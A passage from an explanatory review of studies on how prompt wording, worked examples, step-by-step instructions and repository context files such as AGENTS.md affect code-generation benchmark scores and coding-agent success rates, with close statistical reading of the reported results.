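Khojah and colleagues take the range to mean that prompting makes a noticeable difference in only a little over one in ten tasks. This could be a large underestimate, because gains on some functions can cancel out losses on others.

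Random variation between runs can't explain a range this large. GPT-4o's total number of passing functions varied by about 12 out of 7,072 between runs. If the variation is independent across prompts, the score for one prompt varies by about one point from run to run. The choice of functions also adds uncertainty, with a standard error of 3.4 points for a score near 50%.

The range also does not measure the difference between models. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4o scored 52.2%, Llama3 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%. The gap of about 5 points between the best and worst models is half the range between GPT-4o's best and worst prompts. Researchers who gave the models different prompts could therefore hide a real difference between them or create a false one.

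In the preprint, GPT-4o beat Mistral by 2.7 to 8.6 points under each of the 32 prompts. But if GPT-4o gets the bare prompt and Mistral gets the bare prompt plus the signature, Mistral leads by 50.7% to 47.5%. If GPT-4o gets examples and the step-by-step instruction instead, the two models tie at 50.7%.

Llama3 scores closer to GPT-4o, and which of the two scores higher depends on the prompt they share. GPT-4o led under 25 of the 32 prompts, Llama3 led under five, and they tied under two. Llama3's largest lead was only four functions, so some of its leads may disappear on a second run.

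### The same prompts in a 2026 rerun

Rudyk and colleagues reran some of the original prompts on GPT-4o and got lower scores. On the 195 tasks they kept, GPT-4o scored 42.3% with the bare prompt, compared with 47.7% in the original study. With examples, it scored 43.6%, compared with 51.6%. The gain from examples fell from 3.9 points to 1.3.

The rerun used the same temperature and test procedure but accessed GPT-4o through a different service and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Rudyk and colleagues don't identify the cause of the lower scores. The drop of 5 to 8 points is as large as the gap between the original study's best and worst models, even though the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. A score from an old paper is a poor baseline for testing a new prompt, so it is safer to rerun the old prompt alongside the new one.

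Rudyk and colleagues also compared older and newer models from three families and concluded that prompting techniques "age" differently in each. Examples helped GPT-3.5-Turbo solve about eight more tasks, but GPT-4o only two more. The shift was in the opposite direction for Qwen: with examples, Qwen2 solved four fewer tasks and Qwen2.5 solved about two more. Both shifts are about six tasks out of 195, and the study didn't test whether they were significant. In the Mistral family, the newer model is also about 18 times larger, so any change could come from its size. The results are a reason to retest prompts on a new model, but they don't establish a trend.

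### Telling a model to think step by step

The step-by-step instruction had little effect in the original experiment. In the rerun, five of the six models solved one to three fewer tasks with it, but Mistral-7B solved about seven more.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested the instruction on six models and six Python benchmarks. The average pass@1 fell from about 54% to 52%, which they attribute to faulty reasoning that leads models to the wrong code. But just over half of the net loss comes from two Qwen3-Coder models on one benchmark, BigCodeBench, where both fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. A drop like this could also come from answers that the harness failed to read. GPT-5 lost only 0.7 points on average. In a separate test covering 12 programming languages, the same instruction raised the six models' average score by 1.2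 points.

Unlike an instruction to think, a plan can give the model new information. When Jin and colleagues supplied plans written by GPT-5-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score rose by about 9 points and GPT-5's by 1.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo was getting help from a stronger model, so its gain came from the content of the plans rather than a better way of asking.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, may gain even less from the instruction. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) supports this. On a code generation benchmark, the elaborate method AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score from 90.4% to 96.3%. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 93.9% with a plain prompt, and prompting techniques improved that score little or not at all.

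Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-DITING*, found a similar pattern when models judged code instead of writing it. Each model had to decide whether a program solved a given problem. These are the average accuracies on three sets of programs, in percent:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.4 | 82.3 |
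| DeepSeek-R1-distill 7B (reasoning) | 73.7 | 68.7 |

The two reasoning models did best with the plain prompt, which also beat two more elaborate prompts designed for judging code. For DeepSeek-R1, the plain prompt's advantage over the step-by-step prompt is only about one standard error if the scores are independent, so the two prompts may be equally good. The smaller model scored 5 points lower with the step-by-step prompt, which is stronger evidence that the plain prompt is better.

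GPT-4o gained 12 points from the step-by-step prompt, but its score with the plain prompt was low, almost the same as the 66.9% it would have earned by always giving the more common verdict in each set. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model either, yet the step-by-step prompt made no difference to its average. So whether a model was trained to reason is only a rough guide to whether the prompt will help.

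### Fourteen techniques on ten tasks

In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) compared 14 techniques on ten software tasks, including finding defects, translating code and writing summaries. They wrote ten versions of each technique's prompt, so their results depend less on any one wording than CodePromptEval's do. They tested three general models and o3-mini, a reasoning model.

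No technique was best for every task. For bug fixing and code summarization, a plain instruction had the highest average score. The worst technique usually scored below the plain instruction, sometimes by a wide margin.

The best techniques for o3-mini often differed from those for the other three models. Role prompting, which gives the model a persona, came first in three of the ten tasks, as did a technique that adds similar worked examples, though Santana Junior and colleagues describe role prompting as o3-mini's most frequent winner. The highest of 14 scores on fewer than 400 questions can also be due to luck, so three wins don't show that personas generally help reasoning models.

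The results for code generation are especially hard to compare with those from CodePromptEval, because Santana Junior and colleagues didn't run any tests and instead scored the code with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted for code. The best technique scored 24.4 and the plain instruction scored 23.2.

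## When worked examples lower the score

In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) found that three worked examples could cut a model's score on Java tasks by as much as four fifths compared with a zero-shot prompt. The CoderUJB comparison had no zero-shot prompt for its code-writing tasks, so it couldn't show whether worked examples did any harm.

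### The same tasks with and without examples

The tasks come from CoderEval, which has 230 in Java and 230 in Python. Cheng and Mastropaolo tested GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose open model from OpenAI, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All four are instruction-tuned, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model received every task in three forms:

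- zero-shot, with only the task description
- with fixed examples, the same three for every task
- with retrieved examples, the three solved tasks whose descriptions were most similar, chosen by a search program from 100,000 in the same language

The researchers also varied the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The plainest of their five versions says only that the model is a skilled code generator and should write a method that runs. With this version, a temperature of zero and one attempt per task, the models had these pass@1 scores in Java, in percent:

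| Model | Zero-shot | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 32.61 | 29.57 | 26.09 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.61 | 13.04 | 12.17 |
| Qwen-32B | 37.39 | 6.96 | 17.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.57 | 14.35 | 26.09 |

Qwen-32B solved 86 tasks without examples and 16 with the fixed examples. Qwen-1.5B lost only seven tasks, so with the examples the smallest Qwen model solved four times as many tasks as the largest, though it had solved fewer without them. Its lower zero-shot score doesn't explain why it lost so few, because Qwen-7B had the same zero-shot score and lost 45 tasks.

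Retrieved examples lowered the scores of Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B less than fixed examples did, but lowered the scores of the two smaller models slightly more. In Python, neither kind changed any model's score by more than four tasks.

The study's significance tests compare system prompts with each other, not examples with no examples, but the totals are enough to show that the three large drops are significant. Qwen-32B solved 16 tasks with fixed examples, 70 fewer than without them. At most 16 tasks can therefore have been solved only with the examples, and the two sets of results can differ on at most 102 tasks. In McNemar's test, this makes z at least 6.9. By the same reasoning, z is at least 5.2 for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.4 for Qwen-7B, also far above the usual threshold of 1.96. For Qwen-1.5B, z could be from 0.6 to 2.6, so its small drop may be due to chance.

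### Stricter system prompts recover much of the loss

Each of the other four system prompts keeps the text of the one before and adds a rule. These are the Java scores for the two strongest models, again at temperature zero:

| System prompt | GPT-OSS-20B, zero-shot | GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | GPT-OSS-20B, retrieved | Qwen-32B, zero-shot | Qwen-32B, fixed | Qwen-32B, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
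| Plainest | 39.57 | 14.35 | 26.09 | 37.39 | 6.96 | 17.83 |
| + keep to the signature and output type | 42.17 | 20.43 | 36.96 | 37.39 | 16.96 | 30.43 |
| + handle invalid input and errors | 37.83 | 25.22 | 39.13 | 41.74 | 29.57 | 36.09 |
| + think step by step first | 40.43 | 26.09 | 40.87 | 42.61 | 22.61 | 34.78 |
| + cover edge cases | 40.00 | 29.57 | 39.57 | 39.57 | 27.83 | 34.35 |

When the prompt included examples, every stricter version beat the plainest one for both models, and every difference was significant. The largest gain was Qwen-32B's rise from 6.96% to 29.57% with fixed examples. The published odds ratio implies that, with the stricter prompt, Qwen-32B solved 54 tasks it had failed with the plainest one and failed only two it had solved.

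By contrast, only four of the study's 32 zero-shot comparisons, made across four models and two languages at temperature zero, were significant, and all four were gaps of more than 5 points. Three of them were losses for Qwen-1.5B, which solved 12 to 14 fewer Java tasks when the system prompt contained more than the signature rule. Many of the other differences were 2 to 4 points and don't support ranking the system prompts. Cheng and Mastropaolo describe GPT-OSS-20B as doing best with the signature rule, but add that the gain could be sampling variation.

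The system prompt and the examples interact strongly, far more than examples and signatures did in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues. With the strictest system prompt instead of the plainest, GPT-OSS-20B solved one more Java task when it had no examples and 35 more when it had the fixed ones.

Because the rules accumulate, we can't tell from the study how much each one contributes alone. Adding a rule didn't always raise the score. When the prompt had fixed examples, Qwen-32B solved 16 fewer tasks with the step-by-step instruction than without it.

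With the fixed examples, neither model scored above 29.57% under any system prompt, compared with at least 37% on every zero-shot prompt. But GPT-OSS-20B scored about the same with retrieved examples as without them when the prompt included the step-by-step instruction. At temperature 1, its best Java score came from retrieved examples and the strictest system prompt, 44.78% compared with 42.61% zero-shot. The difference is only five tasks, but it shows that examples don't always lower Java scores.

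### One attempt against five

A low score with examples could mean that the model can no longer find a solution, or that it can but usually writes something else first. Cheng and Mastropaolo also ran the models at temperature 1 and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed. These are the Java scores with the plainest system prompt:

| Model | One attempt, zero-shot | One attempt, fixed | Five attempts, zero-shot | Five attempts, fixed |
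|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.26 | 20.00 | 40.43 | 35.22 |
| Qwen-7B | 26.09 | 14.35 | 41.30 | 31.74 |
| Qwen-32B | 36.52 | 9.57 | 42.61 | 22.17 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.83 | 18.26 | 48.70 | 45.65 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap shrinks from almost 20 points to 3. The remaining gap is seven tasks, which would be statistically significant only if fewer than 13 tasks had different outcomes under the two prompts. The model could evidently still solve most of these tasks but did so less often.

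Suppose GPT-OSS-20B either cannot solve a task or has the same chance of success on every attempt. Its scores would then imply that it can solve about half the tasks with either prompt, and that the fixed examples cut its chance of success on each attempt at those tasks from 78% to 36%. Real tasks vary more than this, so these figures are only rough estimates.

Allowing five attempts per task didn't make up for the drop in Qwen-32B's score. On the same assumptions, the share of tasks it can solve falls from 43% to 24%. But the model still had the ability. When the signature and error-handling rules were added to the system prompt, with the same fixed examples, it solved 42.17% of tasks in five attempts, almost exactly its zero-shot score with the plainest prompt. The rules contain no information about any particular task, so they can't have supplied missing knowledge. More likely, they changed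 the kind of answer the model wrote.

For a developer who accepts the first suggestion, the drop to a low single-attempt rate is a real loss. But 6.96% is a badly misleading measure of whether Qwen-32B can write Java.

### What the examples may have done

The cause of the loss is still unknown. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that larger models specialised in code already tend strongly to write short, testable Java methods, and that unfiltered examples introduce competing conventions. They don't test this idea, and the results only partly support it. GPT-OSS-20B isn't specialised in code but still lost 25 points, and the trend with size is based on three models from one family.

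The paper doesn't show the three fixed examples, so readers can't see which conventions a model might have picked up. If the examples all wrapped the method in a class, or gave it a placeholder name, a model that copied them could fail every test even with the right logic. That would explain why a rule about keeping to the signature helped. But Qwen-32B passed another 29 tasks with the error-handling rule added, so a wrong signature probably isn't the whole explanation.

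Problems with answer extraction may also explain the lower scores. The researchers noticed that stray labels such as "java" in front of the code could reduce a score to zero, and they removed such labels before testing. They may have missed other changes in layout. The paper reports pass rates but not how many answers were unreadable, failed to compile or gave wrong results. Those counts would make it much easier to tell a formatting problem from a programming one. The researchers have released their results, so someone could try to produce the counts.

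The paper's only close analysis of generated code covers zero-shot prompts, so it can't explain why worked examples lower scores. It does show that a small difference can make a Java answer fail. Qwen-32B had to write a method that reads a stream of data into a buffer belonging to the class. Its answers under two of the system prompts were the same except that one also set a field called `position` to zero. That answer failed, while the other passed. The official solution doesn't use a `position` field.

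*FindStatBench* (2026), a study of mathematical programming, shows more clearly how examples can mislead a model. One task is to compute the conjugate of a partition, where a partition is a way of writing a whole number as a sum. The first part of the conjugate is the number of parts in the original, the second is the number of parts that are at least 2, and so on, so 4 + 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. Without examples, Qwen3-235B wrote the standard ten-line algorithm. After seeing five input-output pairs, it wrote a different program that deleted part of its result midway and exited a loop too early.

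The new program failed on all five example pairs in the prompt, which rules out the usual worry that the model fit the examples too closely. The paper argues that the examples led the model to infer a rule instead of recalling an algorithm it knew. This is plausible for a famous algorithm, but the whole decline in that part of the benchmark comes from three such tasks, which are a small basis for a general claim.

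Java itself is unlikely to be the only problem. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) added one input-output pair to prompts in five languages, including Java, and found marginal gains. In preliminary runs, using up to three pairs or choosing different ones made no meaningful difference. But these pairs contain no code to imitate, so they could be harmless even where full solutions lower the score. The difference between Java and Python in Cheng and Mastropaolo's study may also come partly from the examples, because the retrieved examples came from a different collection for each language.

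### Example choice in 2021 and 2022

Researchers have known since the first code benchmarks that the choice of examples can matter a great deal. Austin and colleagues tried many sets of examples on MBPP. Their largest model solved 60% of the problems with one set and far fewer with many others. Repeated runs with the same prompt differed by only about half a point. Even 80 attempts at each problem didn't make up for a poor set.

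The failed programs often referred to things from the examples, such as a data structure that one of the example solutions had created. Some sets of examples also led to long, repetitive answers that reached the output length limit. Short examples that used external libraries worked best.

No set of examples was best for every problem. With one of the other sets, the model solved 19 problems that it did not solve with the best set overall. Counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any set raised the total from 59.6% to 66.4%. Some of this gain would have come from the extra attempts alone, so it overstates the benefit of using varied examples.

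As models improved, examples had less to add. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex on ODEX, a set of 945 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. These are the pass@1 scores on the 439 questions in English, in percent:

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
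| code-cushman-001 | 31.91 | 37.90 | 37.27 | 39.91 |
| code-davinci-001 | 33.62 | 43.05 | 44.26 | 43.58 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.15 | 46.33 | 47.29 | 48.18 |

On ODEX's English questions, three examples raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 and 10 points, and most of that came from the first example. The strongest model gained 1 point, well within the range of chance. In the other languages, three examples raised the strongest model's score by 4.6 points in Japanese but lowered it by 3.0 in Spanish and 2.5 in Russian. The Spanish set has only 90 questions, so its drop is weak evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues made zero-shot prompts their standard because examples didn't always help.

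### Similar examples are not always useful ones

A natural response is to search for examples that resemble the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, tested this on 362 questions from LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems. They gave four models five solved questions, chosen by text similarity, by the type of algorithm or at random. In Java, all 24 combinations of model and selection method scored below zero-shot, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. In Python the results were mixed. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two languages looked like this:

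| Examples | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.25 | 54.97 |
| Random | 53.59 | 50.28 |
| Same type of algorithm | 55.25 | 53.04 |
| Most similar by shared words | 54.97 | 51.38 |
| The correct solution itself | 98.62 | 97.24 |

Li and colleagues report no significant difference from zero-shot, but they tested only for improvements, so a consistent loss in Java would not have shown up as significant. The 24 results also aren't independent, since each model's scores share one zero-shot baseline. Even so, the losses are much smaller than in Cheng and Mastropaolo's study, which suggests that something about that study's particular examples or layout lowered scores further.

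The last row shows that the model could use an answer included in the prompt, but it couldn't get much help from the solution to a related problem.

Retrieved code was far more useful on 1,427 functions from real Python projects. Qwen2.5-32B scored 15.21% zero-shot and up to 36.79% with five snippets from the same project. But these snippets were closer to program context than to worked examples. The better search methods recovered 52% to 67% of the target functions' unit tests, which show what the function should return. The weakest method found few tests, and its scores rose when Li and colleagues added a test and the names of the functions and variables used in the correct solution.

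They also altered the examples while keeping their behaviour the same. Replacing variable names with labels such as `var0` lowered scores by up to 30 points, and names mattered much more than layout. For the LeetCode questions, they used the correct solution as the example, so the drop shows how hard it is to reuse an answer with meaningless names. It doesn't show how much names matter in an example from another task.

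### More examples, or better explained ones

In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples in prompts for translating code between languages. The share of translations that compiled was highest with 5 to 25 examples and fell for every model as the number increased further. Scores for similarity to a reference translation levelled off or fell only slightly, so a researcher who relied on them could have missed much of the decline.

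*Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) reports that fixed examples produced limited gains in accuracy and sometimes reduced it when the prompt became too long. Retrieved examples helped DeepSeekCoder on general Python tasks but could lower StarCoder's scores.

Explaining the examples may help. In *CL4SE* (2026), every model did better with explained examples than with unexplained ones. On hard problems, though, scores rose and fell erratically as the number of examples went from one to five, and no number was clearly best. Models with lower zero-shot scores also had larger proportional gains. This resembles the pattern in ODEX, but proportional gains exaggerate it, because the same number of points is a larger percentage of a low score.

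In some tasks, examples help every model. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) describes a classification task in which a model rates whether a piece of code implements a given algorithm. Prompts with two, four or eight examples all beat the prompt with none, and two examples of real implementations gave much of the gain. The model returns a score instead of writing a program, so it has no code style to copy, and the examples can show what should count as a match.

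## Repository instruction files for coding agents

In the experiments so far, the model usually had only the information in its prompt. If the prompt left out the name of a field, the model had to guess it. A coding agent doesn't have to guess, because it can open the file that defines the field, run the tests and fix the errors they reveal. Extra context may save an agent some work without changing whether it succeeds. It can also add work, because the agent has to read it and may follow instructions the task didn't require.

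Developers often supply this context in a context file, a text file in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code and history). The two most common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents support, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads. This is a short invented example:

```
- Source code is in src/ and tests are in tests/.
- Install dependencies with `uv sync`.
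- The full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Run only
  the tests for the files you change.
- Start each commit message with "fix:" or "feat:".
```

Without the file, an agent could learn the first fact by listing the folders and could probably find the second in the project's README, but it might discover the third only by waiting 20 minutes. The last line matters to the developers, but a benchmark that only runs tests wouldn't account for it.

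*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. The files had a median length of 818 words. About three quarters had rules on code conventions, and half had a rule about checking the work before calling it finished.

The harness usually adds the file to the prompt automatically. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which includes the text of the main AGENTS.md file and an instruction to obey it. Direct requests from the user take precedence over the file.

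### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. The researchers used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks based on real issues in popular Python projects. None of those projects had context files, so they also built 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories that had them.

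Each agent attempted the tasks with no context file and with one it had generated using its recommended setup command. On the new tasks, it also made an attempt with the file that the project's developers had written. There was one attempt per task in each condition. These are the success rates, in percent, for four agents whose models newer ones have since overtaken:

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated | New tasks, developer-written |
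|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 1.8 on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points on the new tasks. The agents made 552 attempts at the new tasks in each condition and succeeded 329 times without a file, 319 times with a generated file and 342 times with a developer-written one.

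### How much these gaps can show

Each success rate on the new tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. If we treat two such rates as independent, the difference between them must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant. The largest changes from the no-file condition are Sonnet 4.5's drop with a generated file and Qwen's gain with a developer-written one, each 8 points (11 tasks).

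Either change could be statistically significant in a paired comparison, but only if the outcome differed on at most 31 of the 138 tasks. These are also the two largest of eight such changes on the new tasks, which further weakens the evidence.

Gloaguen and colleagues report that generated files lowered the score in five of eight comparisons across both sets of tasks. This is weak evidence of harm, because eight coin tosses would give at least five heads 36% of the time, and one of the five drops is only 0.1 points.

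They also combined the agents' results in a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares success rates within matched groups and then pools the comparisons. If the files made no difference, gaps at least as large as those on the new tasks would occur 37% of the time for generated files and 21% of the time for developer-written ones. A gap at least as large as the one on SWE-bench Lite would occur 87% of the time.

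The difference between the two kinds of file is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.038). An unpaired test on the same totals would give a p-value of about 0.15, so the test presumably paired attempts at the same task. But this was one of four comparisons, and the result wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The developer-written files also came from only 12 projects, so the 552 attempts are weaker evidence about such files in general than 552 independent attempts would be.

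The published probabilities imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −6 to 2 points for generated context files and −1 to 6 points for developer-written ones. The results therefore don't rule out an effect, and developer-written files could still bring a worthwhile gain of 5 points.

### Three versions of the abstract

The abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen and colleagues, exists in several versions that describe the effect of context files differently. One listing on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR says the files "tend to reduce" success rates. The abstract presented at an ICLR workshop reports "no improvement", and the current version of the paper says the files do "not generally improve" success rates.

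The results behind these statements probably didn't change much. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported in March that generated files reduced the success rate by 3% and developer-written files increased it by 4%. Those figures match the current table if they are relative changes, since 57.8 is 3% below 59.6 and 62.0 is 4% above it. Readers who took them as percentage points would overestimate both effects. The current paper also mixes the two units. Its 7% advantage for developer-written files over generated ones is relative and equals 4.2 points.

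The main change is in the interpretation. "Tend to reduce" matches the direction of most results for generated files, but developer-written files raised the score for three of the four agents. The current wording covers both kinds of file and fits the significance tests better.

### More steps and higher costs

The effect on the amount of work is much clearer. These are averages per new task, where a step is one action such as running a command or editing a file:

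| Agent and model | Steps, no file | Steps, generated | Steps, developer-written | Cost, no file | Cost, generated | Cost, developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

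Every agent took more steps with an instruction file, whether generated or written by developers. Generated files raised the cost by an average of 23% on the new tasks and 20% on SWE-bench Lite. Developer-written files raised it by about 19%, slightly less than the "over 20%" in the abstract. The averages depend heavily on GPT-5.2, whose cost rose by half with a generated file, compared with 16% for Sonnet 4.5.

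These overall increases in steps and cost are all statistically significant, but the same attempts were too few to determine the effect on success. Small changes in an attempt can alter its steps and cost without changing whether it passes, so they don't show up in the success rate.

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the extra work to agents following the instructions. Agents with a context file ran more tests and searched and read more files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference may come from the projects themselves, since a file is more likely to mention `uv` if the project uses it.

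In a more direct test with GPT-5.2, removing the testing instructions from the instruction files it generated cut the average cost of a new task from $0.47 to $0.37, while the success rate fell by only 1.4 points, or two tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the cost fell from $0.33 to $0.28 and the success rate rose by about 3 points. Neither change in success rate was significant.

The researchers also suggest that the instructions make tasks harder, because GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with generated files. This is less convincing, since a model may reason for longer when it has more to check, even if the programming problem is no harder.

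Agents don't follow every instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined agents' commits (changes saved to a repository) and found an average compliance rate of 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none of them. Gloaguen and colleagues mainly measured the use of named tools, and instructions to use a tool may be easier to follow than rules about style or process.

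### What the agent could already find

Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files didn't meaningfully help agents reach the right code sooner, even though many of these files describe how the repository is organised. They counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the developers had changed in their own solution. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a context file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it when the text was already in its prompt.

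A likely reason is that the agents could get the same information from the project's documentation. To test this, the researchers generated context files as before, then deleted the documentation and example code before the agents started work. They left out Claude Code to save money. Under these conditions, generated files improved results by an average of 2.7% and did better than developer-written ones.

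This makes sense, because a generated file can preserve a summary of documents that the agent can no longer read. The result may also explain why some developers report good results from context files, since many small projects have little other documentation. But the improvement is about as small as the gaps in the main experiment, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

The new tasks also had unusually clear descriptions. A language model wrote them from the original discussion and the developers' solution, and was told to specify the required behaviour without revealing the answer. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench Lite's descriptions in the same way, success rates without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3% to 46.9% for Qwen. Those gains are far larger than any from a context file. An agent can find a function's name by reading the code,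 but the code may not show which behaviour the person reporting a problem wants.

### Faster runs in an earlier study

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that developer-written files made an agent faster. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, attempted each of 124 tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. The tasks were based on pull requests (proposed code changes) from ten repositories.

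| Measure | Median, no file | Median, with file | Mean, no file | Mean, with file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time in seconds | 98.6 | 70.3 | 162.9 | 129.9 |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | 5,745 | 4,591 |
| Total tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | 687,632 | 619,322 |

Median run time fell by 29% and median output tokens by 17%, both significant reductions. Total tokens did not change significantly. Output tokens made up less than 2% of the total, so an agent could write less and finish sooner while reading about as much text as before.

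Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected the results of 50 tasks to rule out empty or random changes, but this check wouldn't catch a plausible change with a bug. An agent could also save time by testing less, whether or not its solution worked. Their results are therefore compatible with no change in success rates.

The findings on the amount of work are harder to reconcile. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 took more steps with developer-written files and used 20% more reasoning tokens, which would normally count as output. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in no more than five files, and chose AGENTS.md files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. Knowing where to look could save a large share of the work on a small change. In Gloaguen and colleagues'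 study, the developers' changes averaged 119 lines, and some were many hundreds of lines long. Neither study varied the size of the task to test this explanation.

### Later experiments in 2026

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each three times per condition. With the project's AGENTS.md file in the prompt, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, one more success in 45 attempts. Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%, one fewer in 51.

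These results don't rule out a fairly large effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Running more attempts at the same tasks would help much less than adding tasks.

Khatri also looked at attempts that failed only a few tests. The agents had usually made a programming or design mistake that no general fact about the repository would have prevented. In one case, the agent had found the relevant rule in the code but applied it incorrectly.

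One file, the AGENTS.md for the compiler opshin, did seem to save time. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. The difference comes from only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, but the warning plausibly explains it because it states a fact that takes a long time to discover.

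Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude and Codex agents, with Codex used in two of their four agents. This contradicts the premise of Khatri's suggestion that the two earlier studies may have disagreed because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude agents.

In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) found that generated guidance clearly helped. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times per condition. It solved 25.5% of the tasks without guidance, 28.3% with generated guidance that summarized the repository's structure and gave some general advice, and 33.0% with a refined version of that guidance. Both gains over no guidance were significant. To refine the guidance, the model attempted invented bug-fixing tasks, judged its own attempts and edited the guidance to address the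 weaknesses it found.

The refined guidance mainly helped the agent produce a change that the benchmark could test. The share of tasks with such a change rose from 41.7% to 56.2%, while about 60% of the tested changes were correct in both conditions. Shepard and Albrecht think the guidance led the agent to the right files. In many of the tasks that the agent solved consistently only with the refined guidance, the issue named a public feature but the fix belonged in an internal module with a different name.

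This agent had more to gain from directions because the researchers limited its context to 16,000 tokens and shortened its command output. The Qwen agent in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues had a 256,000-token limit, so it could explore much more before running out of context. The refined guidance was also more specific than a typical overview, with instructions about which module to trace or which test to run for a particular kind of bug.

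Even so, good guidance for one model may not suit another. Shepard and Albrecht found that guidance refined for one model disrupted a different model's work.

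## Why studies give every model the same base prompt

Guidance that helps one model can disrupt another, but most studies comparing models give them all the same base prompt. Zeng and colleagues tried CoderUJB's context prompt on two base models, then used it for all 21 models in their study. They used it even for defect detection, where it had scored slightly lower than worked examples in most comparisons.

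They describe the base prompts as "not best practices" and invite other researchers to use the benchmark to design better ones. A shared prompt doesn't have to be optimal, but to compare 21 models fairly, it should suit them all about equally well, and a trial on two base models can't show that it does.

### What a shared prompt prevents

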